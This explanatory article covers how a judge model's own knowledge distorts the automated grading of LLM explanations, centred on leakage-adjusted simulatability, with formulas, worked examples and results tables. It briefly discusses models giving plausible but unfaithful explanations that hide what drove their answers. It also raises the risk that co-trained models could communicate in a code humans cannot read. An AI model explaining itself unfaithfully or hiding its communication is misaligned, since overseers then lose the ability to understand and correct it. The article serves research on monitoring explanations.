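# How a judge model's own knowledge distorts the automated grading of explanations

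## What is being graded, and how can the judge's own knowledge get in?

A large language model that answers a question can also write out reasons for its answer, called an explanation or rationale. Some explanations come before the answer, as step-by-step working (a "chain of thought"). Others come afterwards, when a user asks the model to justify its answer. Developers and auditors read explanations to learn why a model produced an output and what it is likely to do on other inputs. They also need to know how good the explanations are, but models produce too many to check by hand, so researchers often have a second model grade them. The model that gave the answer is the target model. The model that grades the explanation is the judge, which researchers also call a simulator, predictor or observer.

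The judge brings prior knowledge, meaning whatever it learned in its own training. If it already knows the answer to a question, it can often predict what the target model answered without help from the explanation, and the grade then reflects the judge's knowledge. Contamination is the part of a grade that comes from this prior knowledge. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a judge has learned from a large body of text, its score mixes what the rationale contributed with what that earlier learning contributed. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model judge may solve the task itself without using the explanation.

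### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or whether the explanation is faithful.

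A model can get an answer wrong and still report accurately how it got there. It can also give a convincing explanation that leaves out what drove the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, worry most about the second case, because the explanation's plausibility hides its lack of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. The worst case may be that the court takes the reasons to be the model's own when they are merely persuasive.

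Graders want to measure faithfulness but cannot do so directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a chain of reasons and compare the explanation with it. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to say would not need the explanation. So graders measure a proxy for faithfulness, in two main ways.

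### Two kinds of grader

One kind of grader reads the explanation and predicts an output of the target model, and the explanation earns credit when the prediction is right. This tests simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the target model's outputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) justify this test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria a model uses to decide, and that someone who knows those criteria should be better at predicting what the model does on related inputs.

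In forward simulation the judge sees a question and an explanation and predicts the target model's answer to that question. In counterfactual simulation the judge sees the question, the answer and the explanation, and then predicts how the target model will answer an altered version of the question. Careful designs run the prediction twice and report the difference, the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

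The other kind of grader scores the explanation against a written rubric and makes no prediction. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) includes a full prompt for such a grader. The grader gives one score from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and another for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). In one worked example, the problem is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4. An explanation that mentions only the need to compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. One that shows all the arithmetic but never mentions the Pythagorean theorem gets 3 for coverage. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) pairs coverage with a different criterion, whether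 each step follows from the steps before it.

A judge's prior knowledge affects a rubric grade when the explanation leaves out steps. A judge that can easily fill in a missing step may not detect that it is missing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's abilities implicitly determine which steps an explanation can skip and still get full marks.

The idea of testing explanations by prediction is older than model judges. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) used the word "simulatability" for the transparency of an entire model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into experiments on people. Their forward test asks a person to simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Their counterfactual test asks what the person would change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal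 (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had people predict the output for an edited input, and this version is easier to run at scale.

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and they often need ethical approval. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model in place of the human observer. When they checked this choice by hand, they needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of their data. A model can work through all of it with uniform quality.

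People have prior knowledge too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer and to set aside their own beliefs about the right answer. But a model judge has some knowledge of nearly every subject a test is likely to cover, and it may have learned it from much the same text as the target model did.

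### Four routes to a correct prediction

Hong and Roth draw their questions from a collection of short yes/no items, of which a typical one is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Suppose the target model answers "no". The judge sees the question and the explanation but not the answer, and it also predicts "no". The prediction is correct, and it could have come about in any of these ways:

| Explanation | How the judge gets to "no" | Would this work for a judge that knew nothing about Aristotle or laptops? |
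|---|---|---|
| "I considered the question carefully." | It guesses from the question alone | Only by luck |
| "The answer is no." | It copies the stated answer | Yes |
| "Think about when he lived." | It takes the cue, recalls the dates and finishes the argument itself | Only by luck |
| "Aristotle died in 322 BC. Laptops appeared in the early 1980s. Nobody can use a machine that does not exist yet." | It follows the reasons | Yes |

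According to Hase and colleagues, a judge's success does not reflect the quality of an explanation when it comes from guessing or copying. They correct for guessing by subtracting the judge's accuracy without the explanation. They say an explanation leaks if the judge can name the output from the explanation alone, and their leakage-adjusted score gives equal weight to the average gain from leaking explanations and the average gain from non-leaking ones. They do not treat leakage as a defect in itself. A good argument usually makes its conclusion evident, and a reader who saw only the sentences about 322 BC and the 1980s could probably work out that the answer was "no".

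The cue, "Think about when he lived", is harder to classify. It does contribute something, and on a more obscure question it might turn a wrong prediction into a right one. But the judge supplies the dates and the inference. If the target model answered "no" because it tends to answer "no" to odd-sounding questions, the judge has built a sound argument for the model and then given the model credit for it. There is also no sharp line between a cue and a full argument, since even the long version works only if the reader knows that 322 BC came before the 1980s. The coverage rubric of Emmons and colleagues calls for all "non-trivial" steps, and what counts as trivial depends on the reader.

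Following the reasons does not establish that an explanation is faithful either. A target model with a habit of saying "no" could write out the whole argument about dates after the fact. Counterfactual questions exist partly to catch this. If the same model is asked whether Aristotle used a wax tablet, the dates give no reason to answer "no", but the model would still say "no" out of habit. A judge that trusted the explanation would wrongly predict "yes", and the explanation would lose credit.

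But the altered question also brings in prior knowledge, because predicting the answer now requires knowing when people used wax tablets. Mayne and colleagues discuss a similar case from earlier work, in which a target model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The counterfactual question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing what the target model believes a dollar bill weighs, which is not in the explanation. The further the altered question is from the original, the more the test measures whether the judge and the target model hold the same facts.

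### What prior knowledge does to the grade

The most familiar effect is that an empty explanation gets credit. If the grade is plain accuracy, "I considered the question carefully" scores as well on the Aristotle question as the full argument, because the judge answers "no" either way. Subtracting the judge's unaided accuracy removes this credit where the judge could have answered alone, but a cue still earns credit when the judge fills in the rest from its own knowledge. The rubrics described above have no equivalent subtraction, so a judge that reads the missing dates into a vague explanation gives it a higher mark.

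Subtraction can also cause the opposite error, giving a good explanation no credit because the judge didn't need it. On the Aristotle question the judge is right with or without the explanation, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, and the full argument scores the same as the empty sentence. If the judge predicts 95 answers in 100 unaided, even perfect explanations can add only five percentage points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. This makes judges with different starting points easier to compare, but the ratio becomes unstable when the possible gain is small, and no rescaling can show whether an explanation was any good on a question the judge had already got right. Chan and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the target model is its own judge. It predicts its own answers perfectly without any explanation, so the gain is meaningless.

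A judge's prior knowledge can also lead it to reject a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Suppose the target model says that Aristotle did use a laptop, and explains that it took "laptop" to mean a writing board held on the lap. If that misreading produced the answer, the explanation is faithful and contains everything a reader needs to predict "yes". A judge that is certain Aristotle owned no computer may still predict "no", and the explanation then gets no credit. A rubric judge may mark it down because the reasoning looks wrong. Finding out how often judges do this requires experiments.

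Older ways of grading had a similar fault. Many early studies scored explanations with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a human reference. Hase and colleagues point out that when the human label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation arguing for A scores higher than one arguing for B. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that relying on human-provided correct answers brings human ideas of what the model should do into the evaluation, which then measures plausibility more and faithfulness less. A knowledgeable judge has access to those correct answers even when the experimenter deliberately leaves them out.

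### Why agreement hides the problem

Suppose general knowledge supports the answer "no" to a question. If the target model also answers "no", the judge's own answer and any sensible explanation both lead to "no". A judge that reads the explanation carefully and a judge that skips it then make the same prediction, so the score for that question doesn't show which judge used the explanation. If the target model answers "yes", a judge that relies on its own knowledge predicts wrongly. A correct prediction must then come at least partly from the explanation or from luck, which is a real possibility on a yes/no question.

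Capable models answer most ordinary test questions correctly, and contamination cannot be detected in those cases. To correct for this, Hase and Bansal balanced their data between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the target model's errors. If errors make up half the sample, a judge that always gives the true label scores exactly 50%.

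Emmons and colleagues, by contrast, grade only explanations of correct answers. A model that fails at a hard task often writes confused reasoning, and including it would mix the model's ability into a score meant to measure openness. They also choose difficult tasks, whose answers a judge is less likely to have memorized. But grading only correct answers leaves out every case in which a correct judge would disagree with the target model.

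Balancing by correctness can still leave contamination hidden. Agreement between the target model and the judge hides contamination, and correctness matters only because it usually produces that agreement. Two models that learned from similar text can share a misconception, and a wrong answer based on it hides contamination as much as a right answer does.

People who oversee AI systems have little use for an explanation when a model does what everybody expects. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that safety work needs explanations because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports refusing a request if, and only if, it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but the explanation is very useful if it is accurate, because an auditor can infer that the model will turn away a student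 asking about the bombs of the Second World War and will help someone who wants to make poison. A judge working from ordinary expectations would get both of those cases wrong, but it would correctly predict the model's response to a request for a bread recipe without reading the rule.

Pres and colleagues also use scores of this kind as a reward to train a model to write explanations that a judge finds consistent with the model's behavior. If part of the score came from the judge's expectations, training would push the explanations toward what the judge expects. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own scores because a measure tends to become less useful once a model is optimized for it.

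## How does leakage-adjusted simulatability work?

Hase and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) in 2020. LAS corrects the simulatability gain for explanations that reveal the target model's output. The target models and the judge in the paper are mostly versions of T5-Base, a text model with 220 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The researchers trained these models separately for each task.

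### Why explanations in words leak

In their earlier experiment on people, Hase and Bansal designed the test to prevent leakage. Participants in the forward test studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The explanations covered only the study examples, so they could not reveal a test answer. This mattered because some explanation methods state the model's output. LIME, for example, estimates how much each word or variable pushed the model toward its output, and it also reports the predicted probability of that output.

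Testing the judge on different items from those explained works when explanations reveal a general tendency, such as which words a model weighs heavily. An explanation of one particular question is much less useful for others. For example, "Anyone can knit, not just women" helps with a question about knitting but with hardly any other. Hase and colleagues therefore had the judge predict the model's output for the same item the explanation was about, which reintroduces the leakage.

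They used two collections of human explanations, and both leak heavily. One is for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Rajani, McCann and colleagues gathered these explanations from crowd workers who could see the correct answer (*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, 2019). For a question about what people do in their time off work, one option is "take trips", and the worker's explanation mentions "taking trips". The correct answer appears in 58% of the explanations.

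SNLI is a set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations for the answers. In one pair, the first sentence says an adult is holding a stick and the second says the adult walks away empty-handed. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", which is enough to tell a reader who hasn't seen the pair that the answer is "contradiction". A classifier that Camburu and colleagues trained to predict the answer from the explanation alone was right 96.83% of the time. They also give an example of an explanation that would not leak the answer, "A woman is a person". If the first sentence says a woman is in the park, this explanation supports "entailment" when the second sentence says a person is there, and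 "contradiction" when it says no one is there.

With T5 as the reader, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA and about 97% of those for SNLI leak. The gap between the 85% and the 58% above means that at least about a quarter of the CommonsenseQA explanations leak without containing the correct answer, so searching the text for the answer would miss them.

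### Three predictions for each item

Hase and colleagues present the problem as a causal diagram. Three things affect whether the judge predicts correctly: the input, the meaning of the explanation, and whether the explanation leaks the output. They want to measure the effect of the meaning, so they need to remove or control the effects of the input and the leakage. To do this, they have the judge predict the target model's output three times for every item:

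- from the input and the explanation together
- from the input alone
- from the explanation alone

Let x be the input and e the explanation. The value correct(x, e) is 1 if the prediction from both is right and 0 if it is wrong. The values correct(x) and correct(e) are defined in the same way for the predictions from the input alone and the explanation alone.

Each item's score is correct(x, e) − correct(x), which compares the prediction from the input x and the explanation e with a baseline prediction from x alone. The score is 1 if adding the explanation changes a wrong prediction to a right one, −1 if it changes a right prediction to a wrong one, and 0 if both predictions are right or both are wrong.

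An item counts as leaking if the judge correctly predicts the output from the explanation alone, without the input, and as non-leaking otherwise. Nobody inspects the explanation's wording for leaks. With three possible answers, a lucky guess also counts as leakage.

Two human explanations from the paper illustrate the scoring. One SNLI pair describes a man of the cloth putting a black substance on another man's forehead, followed by the claim that the men are at church. The answer is "neutral" and the explanation is "You can not infer they are at church." T5 could name the answer from the explanation alone, so the item leaks. T5 answered incorrectly from the sentence pair alone but correctly with the explanation added, so the item scores 1. A CommonsenseQA question asks when people buy more products. The answer is "economic boom", but the worker's whole explanation was "being able to use",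 which is one of the wrong options. That item does not leak, and it scores −1 because the explanation misled T5.

Comparing items only with others in the same group holds leakage constant, which blocks its path to the outcome in the causal diagram. The researchers average the item scores within each group and then average the two results:

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × Σ (correct(x, e) − correct(x)), summed over the n₀ non-leaking items

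LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × Σ (correct(x, e) − correct(x)), summed over the n₁ leaking items

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

They report the result in percentage points. They also tried sorting the examples more finely, by how probable the judge found the output given only the explanation. Using from 2 to 100 groups typically changed the score by less than one point, so the yes/no split seems to lose little.

### Why the two groups count equally

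The last formula gives the groups equal weight, regardless of their size. Hase and colleagues say they chose this to avoid favoring the larger group. The correction depends entirely on this choice, because if each group were weighted by its size, the average would equal the plain simulatability gain over all items.

An invented example with 1,000 items makes the difference visible:

| | Leaking items | Non-leaking items | All items |
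|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Judge's accuracy without the explanation | 70% | 60% | 68.5% |
| Judge's accuracy with the explanation | 95% | 55% | 89% |
| Gain in percentage points | 25 | −5 | 20.5 |

The raw gain is 20.5 points, while LAS is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 points. The raw gain overstates how useful the explanations are, because all of it comes from items where the judge could have named the output from the explanation alone. On the other items, the explanations made the predictions slightly worse. LAS is lower because it gives each non-leaking item 5.7 times the weight of a leaking one.

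A LAS of 10 could also come from quite different explanations that add 10 points in each group, so the two group scores are worth reporting along with their average. Equal weighting limits the leaking group to half of the total, but copying still earns credit within that group.

Equal weighting is a drawback when one group is very small. If 97% of the explanations for the roughly 9,800 SNLI test items leak, the remaining 300 or so determine half the score. Hase and colleagues note that the width of their confidence intervals depends on the number of items in each group.

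Some later papers use the name LAS for a different measure. *REV* (2022), which proposes a rival measure, correctly describes LAS as an average across the two groups. *SCOTT* (2023) and *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) use the name for the plain difference in accuracy, with no test for leakage. The explanations in the invented example would score 20.5 by their formula. Readers of recent papers should therefore check which formula a reported LAS uses.

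The plain gain can also be negative. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), adding generated explanations to CommonsenseQA questions lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%, a gain of −13.1 points. The paper suggests LAS might be a better measure because it weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally.

Leakage remains a problem with newer judges. When Poché and colleagues tested explanations with the names of the answers hidden, explanations that merely named the hidden class beat every genuine method of the same type. They therefore recommend that any test that hides the names of the answers include a deliberately leaking explanation as a baseline.

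### Training one judge for all three predictions

Hase and colleagues train a single judge to make all three kinds of prediction. Each training example contains an input and an explanation, and its label is the target model's answer. For a random part of each batch, they delete either the whole input or the whole explanation, so the judge also learns to predict from one without the other. At test time, they delete the explanation to get the baseline and delete the input to test for leakage.

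Without these deletions, the judge relied too heavily on explanations. Given only the input, it then did worse than a model trained on inputs alone. This weak baseline would make every explanation look more helpful than it was.

The researchers tuned the weight of each kind of prediction in training. For SNLI, they chose 40% for predictions from the input and explanation together, 40% for the input alone and 20% for the explanation alone. For CommonsenseQA, the weights were 50%, 50% and 0%. The leakage test on CommonsenseQA therefore depends on predictions from the explanation alone, which the judge was never trained to make.

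Because the judge is trained on the target model's answers, its baseline reflects that model's habits as well as general knowledge. For example, if the target model tends to say "neutral" when two sentences share few words, the judge can learn to predict that answer without any explanation. Subtracting the baseline removes credit for both kinds of knowledge. A judge that is only prompted has not been trained on the target model's answers in this way.

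### What the scores showed in 2020

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with explanations from four T5 systems, called MT-RE, MT-RA, ST-RE and ST-RA. In a multi-task (MT) system, one network learns both to answer and to explain. In a serial-task (ST) system, one network writes explanations and another reads them before answering. A reasoning (RE) system writes its explanation from the question alone, while a rationalizing (RA) system writes it from the question and an answer. ST-RA writes a separate explanation for every possible answer, and the answering network then chooses among them. For the human explanations, the judge predicts the human answer.

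| Explanations | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: judge's accuracy | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% |
| MT-RE | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% |
| MT-RA | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% |
| ST-RE | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% |
| ST-RA | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% |

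The accuracy columns are for predictions from the input and the explanation together, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

The most striking result is for MT-RE on SNLI, where the judge predicted 93.72% of the outputs correctly with the explanations, yet LAS was −15.83. Hase and colleagues trace the low score to the non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the judge. LAS averages the gains of the two groups, so those gains must add up to −31.66. If the leaking explanations did no harm overall, the non-leaking ones lowered the judge's accuracy by at least 31 points. Since the judge was wrong on only 6.28% of all items, the non-leaking group was then at most about a fifth of the data. Plain accuracy stays high despite this kind of failure because most of the items are in the other group.

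BLEU, the older measure of similarity to a human reference, would not have shown the difference between MT-RE and MT-RA either. Their BLEU scores on SNLI were 19.54 and 19.41, although their LAS differed by 20 points.

The −15.83 score is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, MT-RE scored −5.55 and −4.66. It still came last on SNLI both times, so its rank is more reliable than the size of its deficit.

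The rationalizing systems beat their reasoning counterparts on both data sets. For ST-RE, this is partly because its explanations tended to leak on items whose answer was already easy to guess from the question, where they could add little. ST-RA scored at about the human level on SNLI and somewhat below it on CommonsenseQA. Its explanations therefore had a similar effect on this judge's accuracy to human ones, though Hase and colleagues stress that this does not make them equal in every respect. MT-RA also reached the human level on SNLI, but the evidence is weak because its confidence interval almost reaches zero. On the SNLI development data, MT-RA scored 2.70 ± 8.59.

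Human explanations helped more on CommonsenseQA than on SNLI, but Hase and colleagues warn against comparing scores between data sets that differ in difficulty. A plain T5 model answered about 69% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly and about 88% of SNLI questions, so explanations had more room to help on CommonsenseQA. Scores also depended on the judge, falling when the researchers replaced T5 with another model, RoBERTa.

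### Checks against human judgment

LAS uses a model in place of a human observer, so Hase and colleagues tested how well the two agree. The first three authors acted as the judge on 600 items, some with human explanations and some with explanations from ST-RA. Each item required the same three predictions, and no author saw the same item in more than one role. Unlike T5, they had no training round.

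The authors and T5 agreed on whether the explanation leaked the output for 468 of the 600 items, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. The authors could name the output from the explanation in 87 of the 214 items that T5 classed as non-leaking. The lack of practice on CommonsenseQA may be part of the reason. The opposite error occurred on a question about where one would find more than just a kosher restaurant. The answer was "New York City", and the explanation was that a "kosher restaurant is not in new york city". T5 named the city from the explanation alone, but the author who read it did not.

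So whether an explanation leaks depends on who reads it. Rajani and colleagues found a much larger gap in the other direction. Crowd workers who saw only a human explanation picked the right answer about 52% of the time, while a model trained on such explanations did so 84.5% of the time.

Agreement was weaker on the item scores of −1, 0 and 1, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that corrected T5's prediction, 50 also corrected the authors' prediction and 104 made no difference to it. Of the 85 explanations that misled T5, only 23 misled the authors. The sample was roughly balanced across T5's results by design, so these proportions are not typical of the full data. They do suggest that T5's score for a single item is a poor guide to whether the explanation would help a person. Averaged over many items, a human LAS would probably be somewhat closer to zero than T5's.

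The authors were better than T5 at predicting human answers but worse at predicting model answers. The average difference was 12.83 percentage points. T5 had an obvious advantage with model answers because it shared its design with the target model and had trained on that model's outputs.

The second check used ratings from crowd workers. For 200 items from each data set, workers saw five explanations in random order, one from a person and one from each of the four systems. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation showed why its author had picked the answer. The researchers told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. After the researchers removed workers who gave high ratings to explanations that plainly contradicted the answer, 902 sets of ratings remained.

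The ratings did not follow LAS. Among leaking explanations on SNLI, those that corrected the judge's prediction averaged 3.18, and those that made no difference averaged 3.25. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could identify the output from the explanation alone. In a regression, this added 0.21 points to the rating on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI.

The mismatch may reflect a problem with the ratings more than with LAS. Good explanations often leak, so workers could be rewarding leakage along with quality. Hase and Bansal had also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much those explanations helped them in counterfactual tests. Still, the ratings do not independently support LAS, and its validation depends on the authors' own 600 items.

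### A training game that penalizes leakage

Hase and colleagues also tried to train target models to write explanations with higher LAS. They set this up as a game between two models that learn together. The target model answers a question and writes an explanation. The judge reads both the question and the explanation and tries to predict the answer. The target model earns a reward when its explanation helps the judge and pays a penalty when the explanation gives the answer away:

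reward = α × P(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation)

Here P is the probability that the judge assigns to the target model's answer, and α sets the balance between reward and penalty. The game changes only the explanations, and the target model gets no reward for giving answers that the judge expects. The target model also keeps learning to answer correctly and to imitate human explanations, which should stop the two models from communicating in a code that humans can't read.

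The researchers chose the value of α that gave the best LAS, which was 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the data set and training method. At these values, the penalty is fairly mild. Suppose α is 0.8 and an explanation just states the answer, so that the judge is certain of it with or without the question. The reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an explanation makes the judge 95% certain when it sees the question but leaves it guessing among three answers when it does not, the reward is about 0.69. For an empty explanation on a question where the judge is already 70% certain, the reward is about 0.49. The game therefore favors informative explanations that do not leak, but it still rewards stating the answer more than saying nothing useful.

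Ordinary training requires quantities that change smoothly, but an explanation is a series of separate word choices. Hase and colleagues tried two ways around this problem. One replaces the word choices with a smooth approximation when computing how to adjust the model, and applies the same idea to the logarithms of the probabilities. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples explanations and learns from the reward for each one.

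The smooth approximation reduced leakage in some cases. For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. Only one of the method's four changes in LAS was statistically significant, the improvement of MT-RE on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08. Restarting the same system from a different random starting point changed LAS by more than that. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and it lowered the LAS of MT-RA on CommonsenseQA to −9.15.

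Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, returned to the idea with models of up to 235 billion parameters, about a thousand times the size of T5-Base. They reward a target model when its written reasoning on one question lets a judge predict its answer to an altered version. The baseline judge sees the target model's original answer but not its reasoning, so reasoning that states the answer gains nothing over the baseline by doing so. This baseline takes the place of a separate penalty for leakage.

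In one set of experiments, the question includes a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. The judge must predict what the target model would answer without the cue. Training raised the judge's score by about 35 points. This score combines how often the judge detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. On SNLI, the share of cue-influenced answers the judge caught rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

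The gains were much smaller, about 2 points, when the questions were altered in more general ways, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts had selected variations on which the target model and the judge disagreed about the right answer, so that the judge would need the reasoning. Even so, on legal questions and one of two sets of ethical questions, the improvement came from the target model's answers becoming easier to predict, and its reasoning helped the judge no more than before.

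## When does a knowledgeable judge defeat the leakage adjustment?

A LAS score describes an explanation and a judge together, so a different judge can give a different score. Hase and colleagues checked this on SNLI by replacing T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model:

| Explanations | T5-Base | T5-Base, retrained twice | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 1.68 and 5.34 | −1.09 ± 2.69 |
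| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 1.19 and 1.35 | −0.44 ± 0.95 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 4.93 and 5.14 | 4.74 ± 9.68 |

The row for human explanations is the fairest comparison because only the judge changed. In the other rows, the researchers also changed the target model. Human explanations appear to help when T5 is the judge, but with RoBERTa the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.78 to 1.60, so they may help slightly or do harm.

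The two intervals for human explanations do not overlap, but they leave out variation from retraining. One retrained T5 judge gave 1.68, just above the top of RoBERTa's interval, and there is only one RoBERTa result, compared with three from T5. The shift is probably real, but it could be much smaller than 5.4 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in pretraining, architecture and how quickly each model learns from examples. The swap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of greater knowledge.

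### The same explanations with a better-informed judge

In the invented example from the previous section, 1,000 explanations had a LAS of 10 with a judge of modest knowledge. Here is a judge that knows more, reading the same explanations:

| | Leaking items | Non-leaking items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Judge's accuracy without the explanation | 92% | 80% | 90.2% |
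| Judge's accuracy with the explanation | 98% | 78% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | 6 | −2 | 4.8 |

LAS is now (6 − 2) / 2 = 2, and the raw gain has dropped from 20.5 to 4.8 points. The explanations have not changed, and the new judge predicts better with them than the old one did (95% against 89%). Its gain is smaller because it already predicted better without them. Dividing by the largest possible gain, as Mayne and colleagues do, removes part of the difference between the judges. The old judge achieved 65% of its possible gain (20.5 of 31.5 points) and the new one 49% (4.8 of 9.8 points).

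The table makes LAS look better than it is because it keeps the groups the same. A judge that knows more can also name the answer from more of the explanations. Suppose this moves 100 of the 150 non-leaking items into the leaking group, leaving 50. If one of those 50 explanations now corrects the judge where before it made no difference, the group's score rises by two points and LAS by one point. The same change to one of the 950 leaking items would move LAS by about 0.05 points.

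With so few items, sampling error can be larger than the score. If the explanations change the judge's prediction on a fifth of the 50 items, sampling error from this group alone gives LAS a margin of about ±6 points, three times the score. Something similar may have happened with RoBERTa and ST-RA, where the interval is ±9.68.

If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined, because its formula divides by the size of the non-leaking group, which is empty. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points this out and adds that LAS would be high if all explanations but one leaked. By the formula, whether it is high depends on the one non-leaking item, which alone would set the non-leaking score to −100, 0 or 100.

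### What the two checks cannot separate

LAS uses one prediction to detect leakage and another to remove the judge's guesses, but neither corrects for the judge's prior knowledge. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists three facts: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A second version adds "The answer is True", and a third contains only that sentence.

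In the leakage check, the judge sees the explanation without the question, and the check records only whether the judge reaches the answer, not how. A weak judge may fail to reach the answer from the three facts, but a stronger one can guess the question and work out that the answer is "true". LAS then puts the three facts in the same group as the bare statement of the answer, although only the facts give reasons.

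As the judge's knowledge grows, clear arguments move out of the non-leaking group because the judge can infer their conclusions. The remaining explanations are increasingly vague, irrelevant or misleading, and LAS gives them half the total weight. A system that wrote only clear arguments could have no non-leaking group and therefore no score.

The check for guessing has a different weakness. It records what the judge predicts from the question alone, which may not reflect all of the judge's knowledge. Suppose a judge correctly predicts 60 answers in 100 this way. Adding a cue with no facts in it, such as "Think about what people can do with horses", raises this to 75, and a full explanation raises it to 80. Subtracting the baseline gives the full explanation 20 points of credit, although the cue gained 15 just by prompting the judge to use knowledge it already had. LAS can't subtract those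 15 points because it never tests the judge with such a cue.

Greater knowledge can therefore raise or lower the score. It lowers the gain on questions the judge can already answer and raises it where the judge can now finish an argument that the explanation only hints at. No fixed correction for the judge's ability would account for both effects.

### Does grouping by leakage bias the score?

Hase and colleagues group items by leakage to block its influence on the judge's prediction. But leakage is a product of the explanation, and statisticians are wary of holding constant something the treatment has affected. The method works only if nothing else influences both whether an explanation leaks and how much it helps the judge, and the difficulty of the question can easily influence both.

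Suppose a test set has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Explanations raise the judge's accuracy by 5 points on the easy questions and 25 on the hard ones, whether or not they leak, so the average gain is 9 points. If leaks are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the leaking and nonleaking groups each gain 9 points, and LAS is 9. If explanations leak only on the easy questions, the leaking group gains 5 points and the nonleaking group gains 25, so LAS is 15. LAS differs by 6 points between the two cases, even though each question's gain is the same in both.

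This pattern is plausible, since ST-RE's explanations did tend to leak on questions whose answers were easy to guess. It also affects comparisons between systems. If two systems leak on different questions, their non-leaking groups contain different questions, which accounts for part of the difference in LAS. Comparing explanations within sets of equally difficult questions would help. As a check, Hase and colleagues sorted items into finer levels of leakage, but this doesn't solve the problem because the items are still grouped by leakage. The plain gain avoids this bias, but it gives full credit for copying.

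Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a case in which LAS ranked explanations in the wrong order. They used a version of SNLI with a photograph in place of the first sentence. One generator saw the photograph, the sentence and the answer, and another saw only the answer. The second generator's explanations could not say anything specific about the photograph or the sentence, yet they had the higher LAS, 0.068 against 0.047 out of a maximum of 1. The gap is small, but a sound measure should clearly favour the first generator.

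### Withholding explanations during the test

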